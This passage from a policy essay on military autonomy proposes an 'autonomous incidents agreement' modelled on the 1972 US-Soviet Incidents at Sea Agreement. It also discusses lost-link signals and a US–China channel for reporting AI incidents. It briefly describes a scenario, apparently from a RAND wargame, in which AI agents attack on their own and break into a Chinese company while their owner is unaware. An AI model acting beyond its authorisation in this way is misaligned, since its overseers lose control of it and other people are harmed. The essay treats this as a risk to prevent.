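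Skipping tests can also cause delays later. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force restricted Patriot so tightly that it in effect left the fight. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports a similar argument from the GAO, that responsible practices allow faster adoption. This is plausible for systems that crews would otherwise abandon after an accident, but less convincing as a general rule, because some careful reviews will take time and find nothing.

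Opponents will not wait for American reviews to finish, but a country that fields unreliable agents may harm its own forces first. If both sides cut the time for human judgement, each also gives the other less time to recognise an accident, as happened in RAND's wargame with autonomous forces. The best argument for agreements between rivals is that neither side can fix this problem alone.

### The 1972 agreement and a version for machines

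In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. The agreement required ships watching the other side to keep a safe distance, banned simulated attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and set out signals for announcing manoeuvres. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss them.

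The agreement helped officers interpret what they saw. Once both navies had promised not to aim weapons at each other, a captain who saw a gun turn towards his ship knew this was not normal practice. The annual meetings also let naval officers settle complaints without involving their leaders each time. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the eastern Mediterranean and did not fight. The new rules may have made routine shadowing easier to recognise, but both governments also had strong reasons to avoid a battle at sea.

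*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. A drone has no captain aboard to read a signal flag or reconsider a dangerous turn, so the new agreement could specify how close an uncrewed craft may come to a foreign ship, how it should respond to a radio call, and who may retrieve it if it goes astray.

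The agreement could also include a signal for a lost link. Uncrewed civil aircraft can already transmit the transponder code 7400 to show that their operator has lost contact. An attacker could send the same code to disguise an attack, so the agreement would need to attach a penalty to sending it. It could allow anyone to destroy a craft that transmits the code near their ship and forbid the owner to retaliate. An attacker would then have a reason not to send the code, because doing so would give the captain permission to shoot. A state whose drone really had strayed would also lose the aircraft, but it might have lost it anyway.

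In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the American ship that had launched it was trying to recover it. China returned the drone five days later. A rule agreed beforehand could have given the owner's ship first claim to recover it. That might have prevented the seizure if the Chinese crew acted out of uncertainty, but if China wanted to send a message, the rule would only have made the seizure a clearer breach.

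An agreement's scope matters as much as what it requires. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the missile that flew into Pakistan in 2022 was a cruise missile launched by accident. An agreement would have helped only if it had covered accidental launches and required a call within minutes. Such an agreement would have helped Poland even less when Russian drones crossed its border in 2025, if Russia didn't mind the crossing. These agreements work best when both states want to avoid accidents.

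Government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, produced a text on autonomous weapons in September 2026. Earlier drafts called on states to keep such weapons under human judgement and control and to limit what they target, where they are used and for how long. These limits resemble those in Directive 3000.09 and could prevent some unintended attacks. They would have made little difference to the Fire Scout, which was unarmed, or to the false report about the Chinese ship, which came from an office tool, and the foreign captain would still not know whom to call.

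### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Axios reported that the two countries had also agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", and their next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether either government has used the channel.

In the RAND exercise, players who learned that AI agents were attacking on their own had asked for such a link to China. If agents from an American test broke into a Chinese company, Washington could use the link to admit the error, share technical evidence and say when it had stopped the agents. But Washington would have nothing to report while the agents' owner was as unaware as OpenAI was at first. A Chinese inquiry could still give American investigators a reason to look.

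The channel would probably not have prevented the plan to board the Chinese ship. The officers thought the ship was carrying nuclear cargo, and until someone checked the evidence, they had no reason to report an AI incident. They might also have refused to ask Beijing about the cargo for fear of warning the smugglers. The channel could have mattered after a boarding, when an early admission that the intelligence was false might have made it easier for China to hold back.

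China has refused calls in a crisis before. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China described it as a civilian airship blown off course, while American officials called it a spy balloon. After an American fighter shot it down, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. As with India and Pakistan's hotline in 2022, a means of communication existed, but people chose not to use it.

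For ministers, taking a call can look like a concession. A channel between duty officers would be less exposed to this problem. The officers would need standing permission to report a stray machine's position, course and payload before their leaders agree on what caused the fault. They would also need practice. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline have long exchanged hourly test messages, so each side learns quickly if nobody is answering.
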